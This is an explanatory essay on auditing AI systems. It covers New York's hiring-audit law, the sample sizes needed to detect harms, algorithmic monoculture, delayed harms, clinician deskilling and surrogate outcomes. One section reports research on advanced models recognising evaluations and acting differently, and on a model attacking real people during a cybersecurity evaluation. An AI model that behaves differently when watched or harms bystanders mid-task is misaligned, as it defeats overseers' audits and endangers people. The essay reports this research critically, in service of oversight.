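The audit compares only how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races, or how often it scores them above the median. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tool that advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women. Dividing the women's selection rate of 40% by the men's rate of 50% gives an "impact ratio" of 0.8. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio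 but sets no minimum, and it doesn't cover age or disability.

Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records of how the tool treated real applicants. They may use test data only when there is too little history for a statistically significant result. What the law calls a bias audit therefore mostly measures past outcomes. An auditor can comply without using the main advantage of black-box testing, which is the ability to change one detail on an application and see how the tool responds.

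Wright and colleagues had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because employers largely decide for themselves whether their tools fall within it. An employer may fall outside the law if it gives the tool's score less weight than other criteria, even when another employer's use of the same tool is covered. Wright and colleagues call it "null compliance" when an outsider finds no audit and can't tell whether there should have been one.

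After hundreds of hours of searching, Gerchick and colleagues had found 116 published audits in 44 reports by early November 2024. The audits covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than half contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8, so the law did expose some possible problems. But the quality of the audits was poor. Some auditors who relied on test data generated the scores at random, which can't reveal anything about the tool. Others pooled data from several employers, often without making clear how much came from the employer that had posted the audit.

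Missing information was an even bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had not given their race or sex. Suppose 20 more people had applied in the example above without stating their sex, and all of them were women. If the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 40 out of 120, and the impact ratio would fall to 0.67. If it advanced them all, the ratio would rise to 1. Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits and found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 in the worst case. They note that the worst case is unlikely because it puts every missing person in the same group. When they assumed that the missing applicants resembled the others in race and sex, the figure was 28%.

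The New York State Comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the city's enforcement in December 2025 and found it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that, among 32 companies, the comptroller's team found 17 instances of possible non-compliance and the city department had found one. The department had particular trouble when employers didn't disclose that they used AI, according to a newsletter from the comptroller's office that the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, add that the department did little proactive enforcement and has agreed to most of the recommendations. They write for DCI Consulting, which produced about a fifth of the audit reports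 that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so the firm would gain from stricter enforcement.

New York's experience is better evidence about this law than about system audits in general. The city let employers make most of the decisions and asked auditors for a few ratios. It also had no register of who used which tool. Ofsted, the English schools inspectorate, would have the same problem if it started auditing AI now, because it doesn't ask schools which tools they have.

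### How quickly an audit goes out of date

An audit applies to the version the auditor examined. If a developer updates its tool every month, an annual audit covers one version in twelve. The New York reports often gave no version number, and Gerchick and colleagues could not tell whether a change in the ratios between 2023 and 2024 came from a new model or from different applicants. They found a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some successors appeared to use data from the same period as the earlier report.

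Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) argue in *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* that tests before release can't anticipate how users will respond to a system or what new uses they will find for it. They want auditors to keep estimating the risk that a deployed system has broken a requirement. This is hard because the correct answers may arrive late or never. A lender, for example, learns only after months or years whether a borrower defaults.

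Black-box tests have an advantage here because they are easy to repeat. The lender could keep its 1,000 test applications and run them through every new version overnight. That would catch a change in the model but not a change in the applicants, because the test file would still describe last year's applicants.

### When the system recognises a test

In 2024, Cen and Alur wrote that the results of a black-box audit are guaranteed to match how an AI system would behave in practice. They contrasted this with an audit of human recruiters, who can hide their real preferences when they know someone is checking. The guarantee is reasonable for a model that turns a form into a number. It no longer holds for the most advanced general-purpose models, which can recognise a test and may behave differently because of it.

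*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how the developer Anthropic looked for signs of this in its model Claude Mythos 5.2, using white-box tools to read the model's internal activity during behavioural audits. In 43% of the transcripts, the readings linked an internal recognition of the test to a concrete choice the model made, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier models. But cheema objects that Anthropic gives little idea of how the choices changed, or by how much. Without that information, an auditor can't say how far to discount a good result.

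It would be a mistake to discount bad results in the same way. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), an earlier model, Mythos 5, attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were part of the test, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The researchers recommend that evaluators treat such behaviour as important evidence of a failure, even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

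Test recognition may well become more of a problem. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that "Evaluation awareness may be more prevalent than we believe". *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues), published by UK AISI in May, used 25 expert interviews to study how advanced systems may become harder to audit. The December follow-up, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), found that many of the properties that help people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. A typical safeguard is to have one AI agent review another's actions and the reasoning text it uses to plan them, according to UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

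How much this matters to a sector inspectorate depends on the tool. An absence predictor that receives eight numbers about a pupil cannot distinguish a test from ordinary use. A tutoring chatbot built on one of the most advanced models might be able to, particularly if the tester types questions that no twelve-year-old would ask. The inspector could instead read a sample of real conversations, with pupils' privacy protected, but those would show only how the chatbot handled questions that pupils had already asked.

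## How large must a harm be before outcome figures show it?

An inspectorate that watches test results has to decide how many it needs to detect a harm. An inspector who reads real conversations between pupils and a chatbot has the same problem on a smaller scale. Suppose a tool that rewrites every text to match a pupil's current reading age raises the share of pupils who fall behind in reading from 5% to 6%. In a school of 1,000, about 60 pupils a year would fall behind instead of 50.

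### Ten extra pupils in one school

Ten more children who struggle to read is a serious harm, but the school could easily miss it, because the number goes up and down anyway. Statisticians measure this ordinary variation with the standard deviation, which for a yes-or-no outcome is

√(n × p × (1 − p)) = √(1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 7 pupils

In a school without the AI tool, between 43 and 57 pupils would fall behind in about 70% of years, and 60 or more would in about 9%. A head teacher who saw 60 fall behind would reasonably attribute that to a weak year group.

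If Ofsted inspected every school that counted 64 or more, two standard deviations above normal, it would miss about two thirds of the schools that the tool was harming and visit about 3% of the schools that had never used it. For a single school to have an 80% chance of reaching 64, the tool would have to raise the rate from 5% to about 7%, or 20 extra pupils. That assumes the school knows its normal rate is exactly 5%. If it had only last year's figure for comparison, the rate would have to rise to about 8%.

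### How many pupils a comparison needs

The obvious remedy is to compare many pupils who use the tool with many who don't. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for two proportions:

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

- n is the number of pupils needed in each group.
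- p₁ and p₂ are the rates without and with the tool, 0.05 and 0.06.
- z₁ is 1.96, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. If the tool had no effect, chance would still produce a "significant" difference one time in twenty.
- z₂ is 0.84, which corresponds to 80% power. If the tool really does this much harm, the comparison has an 80% chance of detecting it.

The term in square brackets is the random variation in the two groups. The formula divides by the square of the harm, so detecting a harm half as large takes about four times as many pupils. With these numbers, n is 2.8² × 0.1039 ÷ 0.0001, or about 8,150 pupils with the tool and the same number without. Researchers often work with far fewer. Naqvi and colleagues cite a review of health professions education in which the median study had 25 participants.

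The 80% figure is a convention that treats a false alarm as about four times as serious as a missed effect. That seems backwards for an inspectorate's first check, because a false alarm might take an afternoon of black-box testing to rule out, while a missed harm continues in every school that has the tool. If the inspectorate accepted a false alarm one time in five, about 4,700 pupils in each group would be enough.

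### Pupils in the same school resemble each other

The formula assumes that one pupil's result tells you nothing about another's. But pupils in one school share teachers and a neighbourhood, so a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand pupils from all over the country. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the total variation that comes from differences between schools. To allow for it, researchers multiply the sample by the "design effect":

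design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

where m is the number of pupils in each school. With 1,000 pupils and an ICC of 0.01, the design effect is about 11. The 8,150 pupils become nearly 90,000, or about 90 schools in each group.

Even an ICC of 0.01 implies that schools' underlying rates differ with a standard deviation of about 2.2 percentage points, twice the size of the harm. Counting more pupils in the same schools doesn't reduce the uncertainty this variation causes; only adding schools does. The true ICC may also be higher, since *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most ICCs between 0.00 and 0.20. At an ICC of 0.05, the comparison would need more than 400 schools in each group.

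The table keeps the ICC at 0.01 and varies the harm, starting from 5% without the tool.

| Share who fall behind with the tool | Extra pupils per school of 1,000 | Pupils needed in each group, if independent | Schools needed in each group | Extra pupils across 2,000 schools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.5% | 5 | 31,200 | 344 | 10,000 |
| 6% | 10 | 8,150 | 90 | 20,000 |
| 7% | 20 | 2,200 | 25 | 40,000 |
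| 8% | 30 | 1,060 | 12 | 60,000 |

An inspectorate needs fewer schools if it compares each school with its own past, because the lasting differences between schools then cancel out. If those differences never changed, about 16 schools in each group would be enough to detect the rise to 6%. Real schools change their staff and intake, so the true number is higher.

### No harm in 300 cases

Some harms are so rare that most organisations never see one. Suppose a local authority checks 300 AI summaries of child protection meetings and finds no serious omissions. By the "rule of three", when n cases contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence, which here is 1%. If the true rate were 1%, the chance of finding no serious omissions in 300 summaries would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. If authorities together produced 50,000 summaries a year, a 1% rate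 would mean about 500 with serious omissions.

The rule is a good approximation above about 30 cases. If an inspector compares just five summaries with the notes and finds them all accurate, the exact calculation rules out only failure rates above 45%. That check would still catch a very unreliable tool. Somebody would have to examine 30,000 summaries without finding a fault to bring the limit down to one in 10,000, and unchecked summaries don't count towards that total.

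A chatbot might give dangerous advice to one pupil in 10,000 each year. Across 2,000 schools of 1,000 pupils each, that would be 200 children. About 1,810 schools would have no case, 181 would have one, and only nine or so would have two or more. Almost every affected school would therefore think its case was an isolated incident.

### What somebody has to write down

Pooling the figures solves much of this. If 2,000 schools use the reading tool and plenty of others don't, there are more than enough pupils to detect the rise to 6%, even with an ICC of 0.05. But there is no record of which schools use which tools, and Ofsted doesn't ask schools for one. Without it, only the national rate is visible. If the 2,000 schools were a tenth of the total, that rate would rise only from 5% to 5.1%.

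Errors in the list of which schools use the tool also make harm harder to detect. Suppose a fifth of the schools listed as using the tool have stopped, and a fifth of those listed as not using it have bought it. The difference between the two groups shrinks from 1 percentage point to 0.6, and the comparison needs about 250 schools in each group instead of 90. Updates to the tool can also shrink the difference. If the developer updates it every term and only one of the year's three versions does harm, the annual difference falls to a third of a point, and detecting it takes roughly 760 schools in each group.

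The record could list only the school, the tool, the version and the dates. The developer presumably has most of this already, since it bills the schools and sends out the updates. Schools that choose the tool may differ from those that don't, and pooling their results can't correct for that.

### One applicant, three refusals

Pooling adds up harms that each organisation could in principle have counted for itself, but other harms arise only from the combined decisions of several organisations. Suppose 10,000 people each apply to the same three lenders, and each lender refuses 20% of them. If the decisions were independent, all three lenders would refuse 0.8% of applicants (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2), or 80 people. If the lenders use the same model with the same data and cut-off, they all refuse the same 2,000 people. Each lender's refusal rate is 20% in both cases, so a supervisor who reads the lenders'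 reports one at a time will see no difference.

Researchers use the term "algorithmic monoculture" when decision-makers share one algorithm or use very similar ones. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) calls the possible result "outcome homogenisation" and proposes measuring it by dividing the share of people whom every decision-maker fails by the share that chance alone would produce. For the three lenders, this is 20% divided by 0.8%, or 25. A value above 1 doesn't prove a fault, because every lender should presumably refuse someone who can't repay. The paper's experiments therefore counted only wrong predictions.

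Researchers trained sets of models on German credit records and US census data. In some runs the models in a set all learned from the same people, and in others they learned from different people in the same dataset. Models trained on the same people generally failed the same individuals more often, but their error rates were almost identical to those of models trained on different people. An inspectorate that checked only each model's accuracy would have rated the two arrangements equally good. The effect was much weaker for racial groups than for individuals, so the usual comparisons between groups could miss it.

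Sharing a foundation model (a large general model that developers adapt to particular tasks) gave mixed results. For images, models trained from scratch were more alike than models built on a shared foundation model, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted.

### What happened to real applicants

Those were benchmark datasets. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) uses real hiring data from about 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used the vendor pymetrics. Applicants play short online games, and a model for each position recommends them or doesn't. The vendor reuses an applicant's game results for 330 days, so one poor session can affect applications to several employers.

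Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% received no recommendation from the models. Of those who applied to ten, 4% received none. The average model turned down 41.8% of applications, so if decisions were independent at that rate, the figures would be about 3% and one person in 6,000. This comparison is rough, since people who apply ten times may choose harder jobs. The researchers' baseline, which uses each position's actual rate, was also well below the observed figures. As a check, they reanalysed an experiment that had sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US firms. In that experiment, the number of applicants rejected everywhere closely matched what independent decisions would produce.

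Some of the overlap arose because 42 models served more than one company, but most of it came from different models that weighed the same games in similar ways. The vendor also ran a sample of 939 applicants through 495 models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. Even so, an applicant would need about 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of one recommendation, compared with 10 if the models were independent.

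The study covers only one vendor, which has an unusual method, and it can't show that the rejected applicants would have been good at the jobs. But it does show that the vendor holds evidence that agencies lack. Official US employment data is aggregated and anonymous, so no agency can follow one applicant across employers, while the vendor could do so using its own database.

### Would different suppliers solve it?

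*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that use language models to choose whom to interview. In the simulation, far more applicants got no interview from any firm when all the firms used one model than when they used different ones. Choosing different models from the same developer was only slightly worse than choosing models at random.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. Some correlation is unavoidable because a surprising event misleads every forecaster, but the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. Forecasting differs from lending, so the result may not carry over. A list of suppliers would still give a supervisor some information, but it wouldn't show her how differently the models behave. She could measure the overlap directly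 by running the same invented applicants through every lender's model, without tracing any real person's applications.

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) gives serious reasons to think that all this matters less than it seems. If 100 people compete for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one however the employers choose. A shared algorithm changes which ten, and it isn't obvious that it disadvantages any social group more than a mixture of algorithms would. The paper adds that discrimination may be easier to find and remove when every decision depends on one ranking.

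The argument about numbers works for jobs and school places but is weaker for loans, because a lender can usually approve everyone above its cut-off. Three independent lenders will then make loans to more people than three copies of one model, though some of those extra borrowers will default. The point about detection is good, but it helps only if somebody knows that the lenders share a model and has the right to test it.

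### Better software, worse hires

Monoculture can also hurt the organisations that use it. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) prove that two employers can switch to the same, more accurate algorithm and make worse hires overall. Suppose two employers each hire one person, in random order, from three applicants, only one of whom is good. Each employer's own recruiter ranks her first 60% of the time, second 20% and last 20%. The algorithm ranks her first 65% of the time, second 20% and last 15%.

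If both employers use the algorithm, one of them hires her unless it ranks her last, so she is hired 85% of the time. If both use their own recruiters, the employer who goes first hires her 60% of the time. In the other 40% of cases, the second recruiter judges the two remaining applicants independently and prefers her 70% of the time. That adds 28 percentage points, for a total of 88%. The algorithm makes fewer mistakes than a recruiter, but she is hired less often when both employers use it because they make the same mistakes.

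With these numbers, each employer does better with the algorithm whatever the other does, so an employer that compared its own hires under the two methods would conclude that the software was working. Kleinberg and Raghavan show that, under two conditions on the errors in rankings, some algorithm has this effect for any level of human accuracy, though a sufficiently accurate algorithm does not. The loss may also be small. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on it for one model of a hiring market and finds no grave risk to overall welfare there.

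### Firms that react alike

In financial markets the worry is that many firms' AI agents will buy or sell together. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, split each agent's action into a part that moves the price towards the asset's true value and a remainder. If N agents' remainders each have variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of their average is

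(1 − ρ)σ² ÷ N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more agents join. This is another form of the design effect. Extra traders cancel out few mistakes because they resemble each other, just as extra pupils from one school add little information. When the researchers gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios, the variance of a single model was 0.021, and adding any number of models could not bring it below 0.010. More capable models were more alike, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models is a small basis for a trend, however.

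In a simulated market, acting alike did no harm while the agents had good information. Prices followed the true value more closely as language models replaced traders who acted at random. But when every agent received commentary claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high, the average pricing error in a market of only AI traders rose to five to seven times its baseline. The commentary also told the agents to trade on the lower value, so the experiment partly measured whether they followed instructions. Still, a firm that tested its agent only on accurate data would have concluded that it performed very well.

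Agents that never copy each other will still move together if they read the same news and reason about it in the same way. The earlier experiments are therefore compatible with a study by Hansen and Lee, described in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), that repeated a classic test of herding, in which people ignore their own information and copy the crowd. Language models followed their own information 61–97% of the time, compared with 46–51% for finance professionals. Models may also copy in some settings. In *Machine Spirits* (2026), advanced models switched to following price trends when they traded with others who did.

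Mills concluded that none of these shared risks "is visible firm by firm", and wants supervisors to map which firms depend on the same models and to stress-test how their systems behave together. A supervisor could test trading agents by giving the same false report to twenty firms' agents in a simulation and counting how many sell. No firm could run that test alone, and the supervisor would need access to the agents as well as to the firms' results.

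## What happens when a harm appears late?

An inspectorate can find a small harm by pooling figures from more organisations, but pooling doesn't make a late harm appear any sooner. Meanwhile, the tool keeps taking on new users. If they arrive at a steady rate, the number exposed by the time somebody stops the tool is

people exposed = new users per month × (months to harm + months to report + months to act)

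Suppose a bank's AI adviser steers some customers into a savings product with heavy exit charges, which they discover when they try to withdraw their money after two years. The adviser takes on 50,000 new customers a month. Complaints take three months to reach the regulator as a recognisable pattern, and the regulator takes another six to investigate and stop the sales.

50,000 × (24 + 3 + 6) = 1,650,000 people

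If the product harms 2% of them, that is 33,000 people. Only those who joined in the first nine months have reached the two-year mark by then, so about 9,000 have already lost money. The regulator can still protect the other 24,000 by making the bank cancel the charges. Pupils who have spent two years with a poor reading tool, however, can't get that time back.

Even a larger harm, affecting 20% of customers, would not appear in the outcome figures for the first two years. People might recognise the pattern faster once it appeared, say in one month instead of three, but by then 1.55 million customers would have joined. A quicker regulator would also help only a little. Halving the time to report and act would spare 225,000 people, but 1.2 million would join during the two years when there is nothing to report.

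The evidence is also out of date when it arrives. A developer that updates the adviser every quarter will have released eleven updates by month 33, and the first customers to complain took advice from version one. The bank can truthfully reply that it no longer uses that version. The fault may have disappeared in the third update or it may still be there, and the outcome figures can't settle it, because nobody who used the recent versions has reached two years. If version eight introduced a new fault in month 21, it would not show until month 45. (In a school, the gap of about four years between inspections could add to the wait.)

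### Payment protection insurance

Six months to act is optimistic, judging by payment protection insurance (PPI), the largest British mis-selling case. PPI was supposed to cover a borrower's loan repayments after illness or redundancy. Lenders sold tens of millions of policies, mostly between 1990 and 2010, and many buyers could never have made a full claim because they were self-employed, retired or already ill. Some didn't know they had bought a policy, and others believed they had to buy one to get the loan. Lenders often added the whole premium to the loan at the start and charged interest on it. On a three-year loan at 12%, a £1,000 premium would have cost the borrower about £1,196.

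Borrowers usually discovered that a payment protection insurance (PPI) policy was worthless when they tried to claim on it, and most never tried. The charity Citizens Advice made a formal "super-complaint" about PPI in September 2005. The Financial Services Authority, the predecessor of the Financial Conduct Authority, fined several firms over the next few years and in 2010 issued rules on how firms must handle complaints. The banks challenged those rules in court and lost in April 2011. Firms eventually paid back more than £38 billion, and the deadline for new complaints did not pass until August 2019.

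Somebody who bought a policy in 1995 therefore waited ten years for the super-complaint and about sixteen for the court ruling. Missing evidence explains little of the five years and seven months between the two. If the regulator in the savings example took that long to act, 4.7 million people would have joined.

Insurers paid out a much smaller share of premiums in claims on PPI than on car or home insurance, which was an early sign of trouble. The firms could see that figure every year. It didn't prove that any particular sale was wrong, but it was a good reason to ask who was buying the policies. Somebody could also have done a simple examination of the product by comparing the policy's exclusions with the buyers' occupations. PPI changed slowly, so a complaint about a sale in 1998 was still useful evidence about sales in 2005. Complaints about software with eleven updates in 33 months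 don't stay useful for that long.

### Better practice, worse exams

A school that adopts an AI tutor will see pupils' classwork long before their exam results, and one can improve while the other gets worse. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Nearly a thousand pupils in about fifty maths classes took part in four 90-minute sessions, which covered about 15% of the term's curriculum. In each session, a teacher reviewed a topic, then pupils practised on problems with whatever help their class had been randomly assigned. They then sat a closed-book exam on very similar problems.

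The researchers assigned whole classes to one of three groups. The control group had textbooks and notes. A second group had GPT Base, a chat window much like ChatGPT, running on OpenAI's GPT-4. The third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with instructions to give hints and withhold the full solution. Teachers had also supplied it with the correct answers and a list of common mistakes. These are the estimated marks out of 100, from an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*:

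| Group | Practice, with help | Exam, without help |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| GPT Base | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

GPT Base raised practice marks by 48% but lowered exam marks by 17%. GPT Tutor raised practice marks by 127% and made no detectable difference to exam marks. A head teacher who looked only at the practice marks would have been keen to buy either product.

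Pupils with GPT Base mostly asked it for the answer. When the researchers put each problem to it ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. But its errors of logic lowered practice marks and had no clear effect on the matching exam questions, which suggests that pupils were copying the answers without taking in the reasoning, right or wrong. Pupils who had used GPT Base didn't realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam than they had. Most of the early-adopter schools in Ofsted's study relied on this kind of feedback to judge their tools.

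The experiment provides limited evidence about delayed harm because the exam came minutes after the practice. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) reproduced the main estimates from the released data and warned against reading them as evidence about lasting memory. The experiment shows that a tool can lower unaided performance while raising aided performance. In an ordinary school, the gap between the two might not show until the summer exams, but Bastani and colleagues did not follow students for that long. The size of the loss is also uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 30% based on the published standard error.

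Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan (2026), in *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, that they had tested one tool with "fairly simple prompt engineering" and that much more work was needed on long-term learning. The study also covered one school and one subject, at a time when chatbots were a novelty. Current models make far fewer mistakes in school maths, but students would still be tempted to copy the answers, so I doubt the learning loss would disappear.

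### Does the loss last?

The closest thing to a long-term answer comes from ALEKS, an American online maths platform. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) compared word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which require working with a plot on the screen. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to do word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised placement tests, the odds of a correct answer on word problems fell by 25% relative to graph problems. A fall of that size would take a student from 60% correct to about 53%.

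In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%. Eleven quarters is 33 months, as long as the whole delay in the savings example. A college that watched only its unsupervised results would have seen steady improvement throughout.

The evidence is observational, and the researchers could not see who had used AI. The supervised result is based on 6,698 answers, and its 95% confidence interval runs from a 2% fall to a 44% fall. Four of the five researchers work for McGraw Hill, which owns ALEKS. Still, it is hard to think of a change in the curriculum or the student body that would push supervised and unsupervised results in opposite directions.

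A randomised experiment at Middlebury College found the reverse. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half could use any AI tool they liked. These students scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the others in an unaided test straight afterwards. A week later, they were still 3.9 points ahead and also wrote better essays unaided.

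The way students used the AI probably explains much of the difference from Turkey. Most of the Middlebury users asked for explanations. Those who had the AI write for them handed in better essays that day, but had no advantage a week later, when they wrote without it. That last comparison is fragile because it rests on only 9% of the AI users, about seven people. It does fit a study by Akgun and Toker, described in *The Wrong Test* (2026), in which the gains from AI on immediate tasks had disappeared three weeks later.

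Nobody can predict a tutoring tool's long-term effect just from knowing that it uses AI. The effect depends on whether the tool gives pupils answers and on what they ask it for, and a school cannot learn either from its exam results until long after it has bought the tool.

### Finding polyps without the AI

People can also lose skills they already have. In a colonoscopy, a doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer over many years. AI tools mark suspicious spots on the screen. The usual measure of a doctor's skill is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

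*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compares the unaided work of 19 doctors, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, in the three months before and after the tool was introduced. Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

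With the AI switched on, the same centres found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. A manager who compared days with AI to days without it would have seen 25.3% against 22.4% and concluded that the tool was helping. Only someone with figures from before the AI arrived would know that the doctors had then found adenomas in 28.4% of patients on their own. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some randomised trials of these tools may have overstated the benefit in the same way, if doctors in the comparison group were already used to AI. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, replies that supporting this claim requires checking how each trial was designed.

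There are good reasons to doubt that the AI caused the fall. In Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, notes that the number of colonoscopies nearly doubled, from 795 to 1,382, so the doctors may have been tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, though they might have changed their habits. The increase came after Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and those patients may have differed from the earlier ones. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long the doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest at the start, which can happen by chance alone. In a published reply to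 several letters, Budzyń and two co-authors called the study "hypothesis-generating".

Later results have not confirmed that using AI makes doctors worse at colonoscopy without it. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Among experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm went from 28.3% to 26.7% and then 27.2%. Among less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after the AI was removed, which was not significantly different from the starting rate. A Japanese study, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), analysed 4,712 patients over three years and found no decline in detection in examinations without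 AI.

Neither study quite refutes the Polish one. Pedersen and colleagues (Yuichi Mori worked on both this paper and the Polish one) note that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so AI could cause a real loss of skill that wears off after doctors stop using it. The Norwegian estimate for experienced doctors is also compatible with a fall of up to 24% in the odds of finding a polyp. In the Japanese study, doctors may have improved over the three years for other reasons, which could hide a loss. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling only in the Polish study. I would treat the Polish study as a warning that hospitals should check for deskilling, but as weak evidence that the harm is common.

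A loss of skill is fairly simple to check for. In a letter about the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend that hospitals record performance with and without AI separately and schedule regular practice with the AI off. Without a separate figure for performance without AI, a hospital would not learn about a loss of skill until the software failed.

### When an early indicator can stand in for the harm

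The adenoma detection rate is itself a substitute measure. Doctors want to prevent cancer, but a missed cancer may take years to appear, while the detection rate is available within weeks. Researchers call this kind of early measure a surrogate outcome. A good one shortens the first term in the formula. If an early indicator had revealed the harm from the savings product after three months instead of 24, 600,000 customers would have been exposed instead of 1.65 million.

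A surrogate that only correlates with the later outcome may not show whether an intervention changes it. *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* reports that patients of doctors with higher adenoma detection rates get less bowel cancer, but that one cannot infer from this how much cancer an AI tool prevents. Suppose one doctor finds adenomas in 30 of every 100 patients. A colleague who searches more slowly and thoroughly finds them in 38, and also finds more of the large, dangerous ones. An AI tool could raise the first doctor's rate to 38% by marking tiny growths, most of which would never have become cancer. The colleague's patients would still be safer, even though both doctors would have the same detection rate.

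AI-assisted colonoscopy seems to improve detection at least partly by finding very small adenomas. *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, a recent trial, found that the additional adenomas detected with AI were mainly very small, and that detection of advanced ones was similar with and without it. A larger analysis that Zhou describes is more encouraging. Across 44 trials, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 36.7% to 44.7%, and in the 22 that reported advanced growths, it raised their detection from 11.5% to 12.7%. No randomised trial has yet shown that AI reduces cancers or deaths. In 2025, the American Gastroenterological Association declined to recommend for or against the tools because the evidence on long-term outcomes was so uncertain.

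Practice marks failed as a surrogate in Turkey for a similar reason. They normally predict exam marks because pupils have to understand the work to do well in practice, but pupils using GPT Base could get good practice marks without that understanding. The same could happen at a lender that uses missed payments in the first three months as an early sign of unaffordable loans. If its AI starts offering a payment holiday to anyone likely to miss a payment, fewer early payments will be missed and the defaults will come later.

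An inspectorate can therefore trust an early indicator most when the tool can improve it only by improving the outcome that matters. A short test without the AI is a much better indicator than a mark for aided classwork, because the pupil has to supply the knowledge. It can still mislead about the size of the effect, as at Middlebury, where the lead in the unaided test shrank by nearly half in a week.

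The other safeguard is to follow some people until the outcome is known and check whether the indicator predicted it. Researchers studying AI tutors have mostly not done this yet. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), a trial in UK classrooms, used pupils' next answers on a maths platform instead of waiting for exams. The paper acknowledges that this gives "only a partial glimpse" of their learning, and recommends following pupils for several months and using outside tests.

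*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports parallel randomised trials comparing an AI tutor, Medly, with pupils' usual revision in GCSE biology, chemistry and physics, and discusses how quick trials could keep up with a product that is still changing. Quick trials can test each important version before the next one replaces it, but only against outcomes that appear quickly. A developer would still have to follow some pupils through to their GCSE results, and do so again whenever an update changed how the tutor helps them, because an early indicator that predicts results for a tutor that gives hints may fail for one that gives answers.

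## How can good overall results hide a harm?

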